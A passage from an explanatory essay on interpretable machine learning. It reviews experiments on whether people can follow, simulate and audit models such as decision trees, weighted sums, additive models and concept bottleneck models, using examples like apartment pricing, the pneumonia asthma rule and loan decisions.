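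Another common argument for grouping conditions is that it makes them easier to remember. Lage and colleagues mention the classic example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. But their participants could see the rules on screen, so they didn't have to remember anything. The names for the groups were also new to them, whereas most Americans already know what the CIA is. Lage and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with familiar concepts that appear more often. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

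### Tracing a case and seeing the pattern

Names may help people more when they have to understand a whole rule than when they have to apply it to one case. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) asked 113 people, most of them experienced programmers, to read six short pieces of code and suggest a name for what each one did.

Each piece of code had three versions. For example, one function calculated the variance of a list of numbers, which measures how spread out they are. One version used a single long formula. Another split the formula into steps and named the intermediate results "tmp1" and "tmp2". The third used the same steps but named the results "n" and "mean".

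Meaningful names made a large difference on the hardest function, which checked whether a triangle had a right angle. About 73% of answers were correct with meaningful names, compared with 31% for the single formula. People who got it right were also about 44 seconds faster with the names. On the other five functions, accuracy with the names ranged from one percentage point lower to 13 points higher than with the single formula, and none of these differences was statistically significant. With meaningless names, people did slightly worse on two functions than with the single formula, so splitting a formula into smaller steps wasn't enough to make it easier to understand.

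Most of this evidence comes from one difficult function, and Cates and colleagues call their experiment modest. But their task was closer to an audit than Lage and colleagues' questions about aliens. The programmers had to understand what a calculation did as a whole, while Lage and colleagues' participants only needed the right answer for one alien. This may be why names helped the programmers but slowed down the other participants. Another possible reason is that the programmers already knew what a mean was.

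If names help people see the pattern, a wrong name could make them see the wrong pattern. Avidan and Feitelson, cited by Cates and colleagues, found that misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones such as single letters. An auditor who reads "inv" knows to look up the definition, but one who reads "unstable circumstances" may think they already know what it means.

### Removing details and grouping them

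A lender can also simplify an explanation without inventing concepts by leaving out details that make no difference or by grouping details that have the same effect. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested these two methods separately and together in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*.

In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or mud. The full explanation for a particular flower lists its spiky leaves, its habitat and the size of its head. If every flower in the collection has spiky leaves, the explanation can leave them out. It can also replace "grows in water" with "grows in water or mud", since the rule treats both habitats the same way.

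The experiment used flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants studied two examples that belonged to the category, each with an explanation. They then classified six new examples without explanations and rated their confidence each time. The four groups included 97 people in total, 19 of whom received full explanations.

| Explanations | People | Accuracy compared with full explanations | Speed compared with full explanations |
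|---|---|---|---|
| Details grouped | 19 | higher | no significant difference |
| Details removed | 15 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Details grouped and removed | 44 | higher | faster |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that grouping improves understanding, while removal reduces effort. The evidence for removal is indirect. People whose explanations only had details removed weren't significantly faster, but people whose explanations had both changes were faster than those who only had grouping, which suggests that removal contributed. The evidence on accuracy isn't strong either, because the overall difference between the groups barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

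Neither method significantly changed people's confidence. Across all groups, average confidence was 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 69 for wrong ones. Whichever explanation they had read, people were better at recognising examples that belonged to the category (82% correct) than examples that didn't (70%).

Grouping may have helped by giving people more information. Someone who reads that a flower needs water because it grows in water doesn't learn that mud would also have counted, unless the other example grows in mud. Reading "water or mud" would teach them more of the rule from the same flower. That is a good reason to use grouped explanations, but it doesn't show that people understand the same information better when it is grouped.

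Removing details has a risk that this experiment couldn't detect, because Saribatur and colleagues chose which details to remove using a collection of cases that included the test examples. A detail that is irrelevant within that collection can matter outside it, where the shortened rule can be wrong. If a flower has smooth leaves, grows in water and has a large head, the full rule puts it in the unscented group and the shortened one in the scented group. Similarly, a lender might leave the requirement that applicants be at least 18 out of its explanation of a model, because every applicant so far has been an adult. Staff would predict the model's decisions correctly until a 17-year-old applied, and auditors are often looking for unusual cases like this.

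### Learning a feature that has no name

People can sometimes form a new feature through practice, without anyone defining it. To study this, Soto and Ashby (2019), in *Novel representations that support rule-based categorization are acquired on-the-fly*, blended two unfamiliar men's faces in different proportions, from entirely one man to entirely the other, and used the proportion as a feature. They chose pairs of faces with no easily described difference, such as age or head width.

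Each picture combined two of these blends, and one of the blends determined which of two clubs the person belonged to. Earlier experiments had found that untrained people can't attend to one blend and ignore the other. Soto and Ashby therefore expected people to need long practice before they could use a blend like an ordinary feature.

One group of students had almost 2,000 practice trials over three sessions before the main session of 576 trials, while another had only the main session. Both groups then sorted new pictures in which another blend had replaced the irrelevant one. Neither group's accuracy fell significantly. A comparison group had learned to sort faces by a diagonal boundary across gender and emotional expression, two features they already knew. Their accuracy on new faces fell significantly more than that of either group trained on blends.

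These results leave out students who scored below 70% in training, including 10 of the 36 who had no extra practice. Fewer people may therefore be able to form a new feature quickly than the averages suggest.

In another experiment, 24 students had one practice session of 40 to 50 minutes and 27 had none. All of them then learned a harder version of the task, in which they saw a face for two seconds, waited five seconds, and then said whether the person belonged to a particular club. The analysis included only students who learned the task well enough. Those with practice got about 80% right in the first block and almost 90% in the second. Those without practice learned more slowly and never quite caught up.

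Soto and Ashby conclude that people form the new feature "on the fly" while they learn the categories. They think familiar features can get in the way. Someone who already sees gender and expression as separate may keep them separate instead of forming a new feature that runs diagonally across both. Loan officers already think of income and debt as separate features, so they might not learn to see income minus debt as a single quantity, even after studying hundreds of old files. This is speculative, because reading figures is very different from looking at faces. Soto and Ashby also don't expect their results to hold for every feature that people find hard to separate. Brightness and saturation, for instance, may behave differently.

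Students who had learned a blend could sort the faces, but they would struggle to tell an auditor what they were looking for. A lender that writes "debt minus income" in its policy avoids this problem, and its staff don't have to discover the feature themselves.

### Checking the definition

"Debt minus income" makes the policy easier because the definition is short and both amounts are on the application form. Staff can learn it once and use it for every applicant. Unlike the eight-leaf tree, it also lets an auditor see that each extra thousand of income offsets a thousand of debt, and ask whether that trade-off is sensible.

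The definition of a score that combines 40 features may be as long as the original model, so anyone who needs to understand the score faces the same difficulty as before. A clerk can check that rejection letters match the scores on file without understanding the score, but a colleague who advises rejected applicants needs to know how each feature affects it. Similarly, when a neural network is built from learned concepts, a person may be able to follow the last step, from the concepts to the decision, without knowing how the network computes whether a concept applies.

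Definitions that several rules share also change where mistakes occur. Suppose the lender uses "settled" in ten rules, but the computer marks people as settled after three months in a job instead of three years. The mistake affects all ten rules, and the lender can fix it by correcting one definition. But an auditor who takes each applicant's "settled" status from the screen could test every rule and find that it works as written. To discover the mistake, the auditor would have to check the application forms to see when people started their jobs.

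## Does being able to simulate a model help people catch its mistakes?

An auditor who knows a lender's rules, and has traced every feature back to the application forms, can work out the model's decision on any applicant but may still miss bad decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In three of the four, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting one of its large mistakes.

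### Pricing apartments with a visible model

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. The model was a weighted sum, and its simpler version used only two of the eight features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

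The other version kept these three numbers and added weights for the remaining six features. Some participants saw the weights, while others had a black box, which showed only the prediction. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000. For these apartments, the groups therefore received the same advice and differed only in what they knew about how it was calculated.

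All participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

| What participants saw | People in the first experiment | People in the second experiment | Guesses about the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature model, weights visible | 248 | 150 | most accurate |
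| Eight-feature model, weights visible | 247 | 150 | least accurate |
| Two-feature model, weights hidden | 247 | 147 | in between |
| Eight-feature model, weights hidden | 256 | 151 | in between |
| No model | 252 | 152 | not asked |

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at forward simulation, as the researchers had expected. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none of the model's parts.

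On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying its predictions. People with the visible two-feature model understood it better than people with the hidden eight-feature model understood theirs, but both groups deviated from their model's predictions by about the same amount.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The formula gives $700,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $1,190,000, but the apartment had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that few buyers of a one-bedroom apartment would want.

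On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who couldn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights made larger errors about the sale price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

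The second experiment divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people who lived elsewhere. The results were almost the same, and the difference on the three-bathroom apartment was at least as clear.

### Why the visible weights got in the way

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all twelve prices before hearing about the model. They then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the model's weights were as good as everyone else at correcting its mistakes.

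One of the two possible explanations Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave was that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment, so they never notice its unusual number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at each apartment without that distraction.

The other was anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's estimate was still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had probably just entered about $1.5 million. Those with a black box had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. If this explanation is right, simulating the model accurately moved people's own estimates towards its mistaken one.

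The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature version and did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction. With each unusual apartment, half of the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. One of these apartments was the three-bathroom one from before. The other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1,140,000.

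Without the message, people again stayed closer to the inflated predictions for both apartments when they could see the weights. They hadn't entered a guess about the model, so anchoring on such a guess can't fully explain the result. With the message, participants corrected the model more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant.

This fits the distraction explanation better for the larger apartment, where the difference between visible and hidden weights nearly disappeared. For the smaller one, the difference was still in the same direction (p = 0.10), so the message may only have reduced it. The visible weights could also have persuaded people. "Each bathroom is worth $350,000" is a reason to believe the price, and a warning about bathrooms weakens that reason.

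The researchers recommend asking people for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases automatically, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them. Automatic flagging would require a way to detect unusual cases, which the researchers identified by hand in their experiment.

The researchers had also found the model's flaw by reading its formula. They saw the $350,000 weight, realised that extra bathrooms would push the price absurdly high, and chose the unusual apartments accordingly. Participants had the same formula, but they were pricing whichever apartment came next rather than looking for one on which the formula would fail, as the researchers were.

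### Testing cases or reading the rules

An auditor can look for faults by testing cases or by reading the model. Suppose a faulty region contains a share p of all cases, and the auditor tests cases drawn at random. Each one misses the region with probability 1 − p, so n of them all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

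| Share of cases in the faulty region | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a model wrongly decides a small share p of cases, an auditor needs to check roughly 3/p randomly chosen files to have a good chance of finding a mistake. The lender's rule with exceptions wrongly rejects one applicant in 500, so the auditor would need about 1,500 files.

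Auditors who find one faulty region may still have missed others. If a model has ten separate faulty regions that each cover 0.1% of cases, a random sample of 299 cases will reach fewer than three of them on average.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong decision they see. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 598 cases instead of 299 for a region that covers 1%. This is a particular problem in lending, because an applicant who was wrongly rejected never gets the chance to repay, so the file contains nothing to contradict the decision.

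Finally, random cases cover only the population they come from. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to invent their three-bathroom apartment, so an auditor who sampled from their sales data would never have found it.

Reading a model's rules can be much faster than checking individual cases. An auditor who reads "reject anyone who earns between 40,000 and 45,000 and owes less than 2,000" can see that something is wrong without opening any applicant's file. This works however few applicants the rule affects, because a condition that applies to one person in a million takes up as much room on the page as one that applies to half the population.

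But the auditor has to recognise that the condition is wrong, and a weighted sum that gives debt a weight of 2 looks as sensible as one that gives it a weight of 1.5.

The two methods work well together. An auditor who becomes suspicious of a condition while reading can pull 20 files that meet it, instead of searching 1,500 random files to find one.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of their programs learned rules from patient records, including the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

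The rule fit the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without that care.

Anyone can simulate the rule after reading it once. A nurse who knew it could tell whether it applied to each patient and whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, but this would not reveal the danger.

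Random testing wouldn't reveal the problem with the asthma rule either. If an auditor compared the model's predictions with the records of 10,000 patients, the rule would appear correct, because the patients with asthma really had survived more often. An auditor can use the formula (1 − p)^n to work out how many cases are needed to hit a faulty region, but here every hit would look like a correct prediction.

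Readers can see the problem only if they know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they can explain it only if they also know how hospitals treat these patients. Experiments on simulation often deliberately exclude this kind of knowledge. Lage and colleagues asked about aliens so that participants' existing beliefs wouldn't affect the results. This is a good way to measure whether people can follow rules, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a wrong rule, because they have no knowledge of aliens to check it against.

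The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have dealt with the asthma pattern, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant patients had also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have seen it. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a visible weight that the researchers could change.

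Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the same project. An additive model is like a weighted sum, except that each feature has its own curve instead of a single weight. This one had 46 curves, one for each feature, and ten terms for pairs of features. It scored slightly higher than logistic regression on this dataset (0.857 against 0.843), and the asthma pattern appeared again.

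In the other curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but said that this needed investigation. An odd-looking curve gives people a reason to look for evidence, but the model didn't contain the evidence on treatment.

Some curves are misleading unless the reader knows how the data was entered. The dataset had no heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, apparently because normal values had been entered as zero. The model had no data to learn from in that range, so its curve for heart rate was flat there. A reader who didn't know this could conclude that differences within the range don't matter.

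A reader can recognise that a condition is wrong without knowing what should replace it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit to a pneumonia model that gives patients with asthma an average risk. The paper calls this change conservative because one might argue that their risk should be above average.

Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) argues that the original model is right for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care, and patients with asthma fare well under it. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

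The asthma rule is good evidence that reading a model can expose an error that testing would miss. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other errors the researchers read without noticing.

### Judging what a set of rules allows

The asthma rule looks wrong by itself. Other faults come from what several rules allow together, and a reader can miss them when each rule seems sensible. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can find such faults in rules written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about time, such as "stay away from the red agents for the whole game" or "reach the flag at some point in the first 20 steps". Engineers use it to specify what robots may do.

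The experiment had 62 adult participants. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited specialists in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each participant judged 30 scenarios from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which didn't move.

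Participants saw the starting positions and a set of rules for blue's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could obey them, or that some plan could obey them and still lose. They had practised beforehand with feedback, and they earned money for each correct answer.

They were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing at random would score 33%, but half of the sets of rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

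The mistakes also tended to be the dangerous kind. Participants were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Checking one plan is close to forward simulation, since the person follows a path and sees where it leads. But to show that rules are unsafe, they have to find a losing plan that nobody has shown them.

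People seem to be better at checking a single plan. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, in which participants judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related logic. These participants were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, but they already knew the logic and had only two answers to choose from, so the difference in task isn't the only reason for the gap.

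Each set of rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the poor results.

People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists in formal methods don't necessarily practise checking rules by hand. They think training in auditing or quality assurance, where people learn to look for ways that rules get broken, might help more.

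In a follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 participants played a simpler game and only had to say whether the rules were valid, meaning that they guaranteed a win. Two of the three groups had to draw example paths before answering, either three winning paths to call the rules valid or one losing path to call them invalid. For one of these groups, software also checked that the paths obeyed the rules.

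| Group | Accuracy (guessing would score 50%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% |
| Draw paths | 66% |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% |

These differences weren't statistically significant, although with about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The task may also have made it too easy to justify a wrong answer. The rules are unsafe if even one path loses, so three winning paths prove very little, just as three fair loan decisions don't show that a lender's policy is fair. Someone who wrongly believed that the rules were safe could draw three winning paths and feel more certain.

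### Newer experiments with flawed models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured more directly whether people can find errors in a model when they can see its structure. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) began by deliberately training an additive model of hourly bike rentals on too little data, so that some of its curves were implausible. For example, it predicted more rentals at high wind speeds.

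The 42 participants could see all the curves, and the researchers told them that the model was imperfect. They practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and then made predictions for new cases. Their average error was 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model.

The participants then answered multiple-choice questions about where the model went wrong. They picked the right region 33% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew the right region only about 20% of the time. They did somewhat better on questions about how the model behaved, getting 48% right compared with 20% expected from guessing. Half of the participants had a chatbot to help them understand the curves and the others had written answers to common questions, but the type of help made no significant difference.

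So people can correct a model's predictions without being able to say what is wrong with the model. The participants may have relied on common sense about cycling in strong wind, or on the feedback they got during practice. A loan officer could likewise override a bad decision without being able to tell the lender which part of the model to fix.

Everyone in that experiment saw the curves, so it can't show whether the curves helped. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel et al., 2025) compared people who saw the curves with people who didn't, using 280 participants and a better model of the same bike rentals. The average error was 109 bikes with the curves and 116 without, which wasn't a significant difference. But the model's average error was only about 80, so most participants would have done best to copy it. This makes the second experiment a weak test of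 whether seeing the curves helps people find serious faults.

The most encouraging result comes from concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that first detect named concepts in their input and then combine them, usually in a weighted sum. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested two such models with 705 people. One sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other told two species of sparrow apart from concepts such as "striped chest".

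Each participant classified ten emails or ten birds, and the model was wrong about two of the ten. Some people worked without the model, and some saw only its answer. Others also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and some of them could switch concepts on or off to see whether the answer changed.

On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). On the birds the model got wrong, the groups did not differ significantly.

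Even so, the email result points the opposite way from the apartment experiments, possibly because the screens showed different kinds of information. "Time pressure: detected" is a claim about the email that the reader can check by reading it. In the apartment experiments, the model's weights and the facts about each apartment were all displayed correctly. The error arose because the formula left out the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms, and checking the displayed numbers wouldn't have revealed that.

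Familiarity may also matter. Most people have seen fraudulent emails and have some idea of what one looks like, so they can check the model's answer against their own judgment. They usually can't do this when the model identifies sparrows, because few people can tell a Le Conte's sparrow from a Savannah sparrow.

Many participants made little use of the chance to correct the model. Participants who could change the concepts changed 22% of the wrongly detected ones in the email study and 33% in the bird study. In both studies, about a third of these participants never changed any.

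## What evidence supports the label "interpretable by construction"?

Designers of concept bottleneck models often call them "interpretable by construction", a label that people have applied to decision trees and weighted sums for much longer. The label does not guarantee that people can follow a model or will correct it. People got more than a fifth of decision-tree outputs wrong with the tree in front of them, and about a third of the participants who could correct a concept model never did so. A lender that buys a model with this label may therefore find that its staff have trouble following or checking it.

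### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for these models in a 2019 article, which argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation fitted to a complex model afterwards can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. The surrogates for the wine and mushroom networks, for instance, disagreed with them on one case in ten. If the lender's model is itself a small tree, the tree is the explanation, so the two can't disagree.

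Rudin also denied that users have to give up accuracy for interpretability, at least when the data are a table of meaningful features. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) supports this with a comparison of six methods on twelve datasets, most of them medical. An additive model had the best average score, 0.853, where chance is 0.5. The best of three opaque methods, which all combine many trees, averaged 0.838. But eleven of the datasets had fewer than 600 cases, so a flexible model had little to learn from. On the only large dataset, an opaque method was slightly ahead (0.996 against 0.991).

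Neither argument establishes that people understand the simpler models. A tree with a thousand questions is also a perfectly faithful explanation of itself.

### The main families

| Family | How it decides | What can make it hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse tree | asks a short chain of questions about single features | the number of questions in the whole tree |
| Rule list | uses the first rule that fits the case | each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed |
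| Point-scoring system | adds up small whole numbers and compares the total with a threshold | why each condition earns the points it does |
| Additive model | reads a value from one curve per feature and adds the values | many curves, and sometimes extra terms for pairs of features |
| Concept model | detects named concepts and then combines them | whether the model detects each concept correctly |
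| Part-based image model | compares parts of an image with learned examples | whether the evidence really comes from that part |

A lender's rule list might reject anyone with more than three missed payments, then approve anyone who earns at least 40,000, then approve anyone who owes less than 5,000, and reject everyone else. The third rule applies only to applicants who earn less than 40,000 and have missed no more than three payments, although read alone it seems to cover everyone who owes less than 5,000.

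Point-scoring systems, such as scorecards and tallies, can be hard to learn from examples, as the two-out-of-three rule was. They can only apply a cutoff to a weighted sum, so assigning points to two separate conditions cannot reproduce an exclusive-or rule.

Researchers who call a model "interpretable by construction" usually offer one of four kinds of evidence. They limit the model's form, define interpretability mathematically, have experts read the model, or measure what people can do with it.

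### Limits on form

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets. They adopt Lipton's idea of simulatability, but in the benchmark they apply it by limiting the model's structure. For example, ordinary decision trees could be at most six questions deep.

A tree of depth six can contain 63 questions. The trees that people used to predict wines and mushrooms had at most seven, and participants still made many mistakes. Billa and colleagues limited the depth to six because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. That is a sensible reason to exclude deeper trees, but it doesn't show that people can simulate the shallower ones. Billa and colleagues didn't test the trees on people, and they acknowledge that they didn't try to measure interpretability itself, because researchers have no agreed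 way to do so.

"Interpretable" also has several senses in their benchmark. Trees qualify as simulatable, while weighted sums and additive models qualify because a reader can examine each part separately. K-nearest neighbours qualifies because a reader can inspect its procedure, which finds the stored cases most similar to the new one (up to 100 in this benchmark) and predicts the most common outcome among them. A loan officer could understand that procedure in a minute, but to predict a decision, the officer would have to compare the applicant with every past applicant on file.

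Structural limits work best for comparing models of the same kind. Billa and colleagues found that searching for the smallest accurate tree produced much smaller trees than the usual method, with similar accuracy. The search took roughly 100 times as long, but the extra time may be worthwhile for a lender that trains a model once and reads it for years.

Counts are less reliable for comparing different kinds of model. Krishnamoorthy counted the conditions a reviewer would have to read to audit a whole model. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the count was 1,478 for XGBoost, an opaque method that adds up many trees, and 12,593 for the additive model, because each of its curves has many small steps. But a doctor can see at a glance that a curve rises with age, and can't see this from XGBoost's trees. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the count measures workload, not mental difficulty.

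### Readable rules that conflict

Some additive models use rules instead of curves. Each rule has a number of points, and the model adds the points of every rule that fits the case. Suppose a lender's model includes these two:

- Add 3 points if income is at least 30,000 and debt is below 10,000.
- Subtract 1 point if income is at least 28,000 and debt is below 11,000.

Both rules are easy to read, but the second has to be read with the first. Everyone who meets the first rule also meets the second, and these applicants gain 2 points overall. Only people in the narrow band between the two sets of limits lose a point overall. A reader who checks the second rule on its own will think it penalises people for having a decent income and little debt.

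Krishnamoorthy fitted three existing methods to five datasets and found conflicts like this with all three. In a model that classified crabs, one rule had a weight of −1.23 and another had a weight of +0.17. Each applied to 38 crabs, and 36 crabs fell under both. The same model also had seven rules that used the same two features with slightly different limits. In ten pairs of these rules, one rule covered every case that the other did. In models built with this method, an average of 7 to 19 rules applied to each new case, depending on the dataset, and as many as 35 applied to a single crab.

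One feature in those crab rules, "index", appears to be each crab's number within its group in the original data, not a measurement of the crab. People can read the rules without knowing this, but only someone who knows what the column contains would think to question its use.

Krishnamoorthy addresses this by letting each original feature appear in only one tree. The program grows a small tree, removes the features it used, and grows the next tree from the rest. It then discards the trees' provisional values and calculates new weights for all their endings together. For a lender, income and debt might end up in one tree, and missed payments and years in the job in another. Each applicant reaches one ending per tree, so two trees can't assign conflicting weights based on income.

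The standard version still lets some separate terms use the same feature. A strict version forbids this and lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.813. Nobody has shown that either version is easier for people to use. Krishnamoorthy did not test the method with people, and writes that studies with domain experts are needed to learn whether it speeds up review and improves decisions.

Even after the overlaps are removed, different rules can describe the data equally well. One breast cancer rule used a measure of variation in the radius of cell nuclei. When Krishnamoorthy removed a different feature and retrained the model, the new rule used variation in the area of the nuclei instead and picked out exactly the same patients. A doctor who read only the first model might conclude that radius matters and area doesn't.

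### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, try to replace informal claims about interpretability with conditions a computer can check. They start with three requirements. The model and its user must agree on what each concept means, the model's output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in a way the user can work through.

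Each requirement is stated as a symmetry, which describes what stays the same when something else changes. If an apple starts to look larger to the user, the model's score for "size" must also go up. If turning the apple upside down changes no concept, the output must stay the same.

The third symmetry depends on which kinds of function the user can handle. For a user who can handle weighted sums, the test is

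f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

for every concept value c and every shift δ. In words, moving the same distance up and down must change the output by equal and opposite amounts. Take the lender's score of income minus twice the debt. An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 10,000 scores 10,000. With a debt of 8,000 the score is 14,000, and with 12,000 it is 6,000, which average 10,000 again. A curve that bends would fail the test.

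Conditions like these can expose faults without any participants. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image with increasing amounts of red and tested whether three vision-language models ranked them correctly. All three made many errors, and two sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places. A designer who used such a model to supply the "red" labels for a concept model would get a concept whose name didn't match its behaviour.

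But the third symmetry assumes what experiments with people would have to establish. Every weighted sum passes the test above, whether it has two terms or two thousand. Barbiero and colleagues recognise that nobody could process a rule with a thousand conditions. Their framework allows a designer to add a limit on size, but it doesn't specify what the limit should be.

They also trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 word pieces. The last step, from concepts to the next word piece, is linear, so it satisfies the third symmetry. To work out that step by hand, a person might have to compare 2,000 sums of 623 terms each.

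When Barbiero and colleagues' language model used concepts alone, it had more than ten times the perplexity of an opaque model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Most of the gap closed when they added a residual, a second component that can use any information in the text. These results are less favourable than their report that their models match opaque ones without any compromise on interpretability.

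A lender could do something similar by publishing a scorecard and then adding an unpublished adjustment to every total. In Barbiero and colleagues' preferred design, the residual can't influence how the concept component learns, and users can switch the residual off. But the model that comes close to the opaque one uses both components, so its next word can change when no concept has changed. When they switched the residual off, perplexity returned to about the level of concepts alone.

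None of their main experiments involved people. They argue that formal properties don't require user studies, but accept that a user study could refute a claim about what people can predict. This distinction is reasonable as long as nobody treats proof of a formal property as evidence for a claim about what people can predict.

### Experts who read the model

Experts can find faults that no count or formal condition would reveal, as the researchers did with the asthma rule. The strength of their approval as evidence depends on whether they could have withheld it.

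Krishnamoorthy compared the rules of a heart disease model with three groups of features that doctors recognise. Across 15 rounds of training, every model used features from at least two of the groups. Almost any model would have done so, because the groups include 11 of the dataset's 13 features, and one feature, the result of a heart scan, belongs to two of them.

A cardiologist who read the rules might have been less satisfied. One rule multiplies a patient's resting blood pressure by the code for the scan result and checks whether the product is above 315. This check counts as a single condition in the measure of audit workload. A doctor could say whether high blood pressure or an abnormal scan is a bad sign, but would have trouble judging a cutoff for the two multiplied together.

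### Image parts and a test with 33 people

A part-based image model might identify a bird because its wing looks like those of a known species. Many such models use a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. After a few steps, the numbers stored for the wing may also contain information about the head.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested whether existing models rely on the parts they display. The test painted over a part with a plain colour and measured how much evidence the model still assigned to it. Across five models, an average of 66% to 86% of the original evidence remained, depending on the model. When each part could use only its own patches, one model's accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, and the other four lost between 33 and 48 percentage points. Designers had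 built these models to make the explanation part of the decision, but most of the evidence displayed for a part came from outside it.

Tomczyk and colleagues built a model that processes each part of a bird separately. It scores each species by adding one term for each part and one for each pair of parts. It identified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for a version that let all the parts exchange information.

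The model's guarantee applies only after the model has found the bird and divided it into parts, and that earlier step uses the whole image. Replacing the background with one from another photo changed the prediction for 21.5% of the test images.

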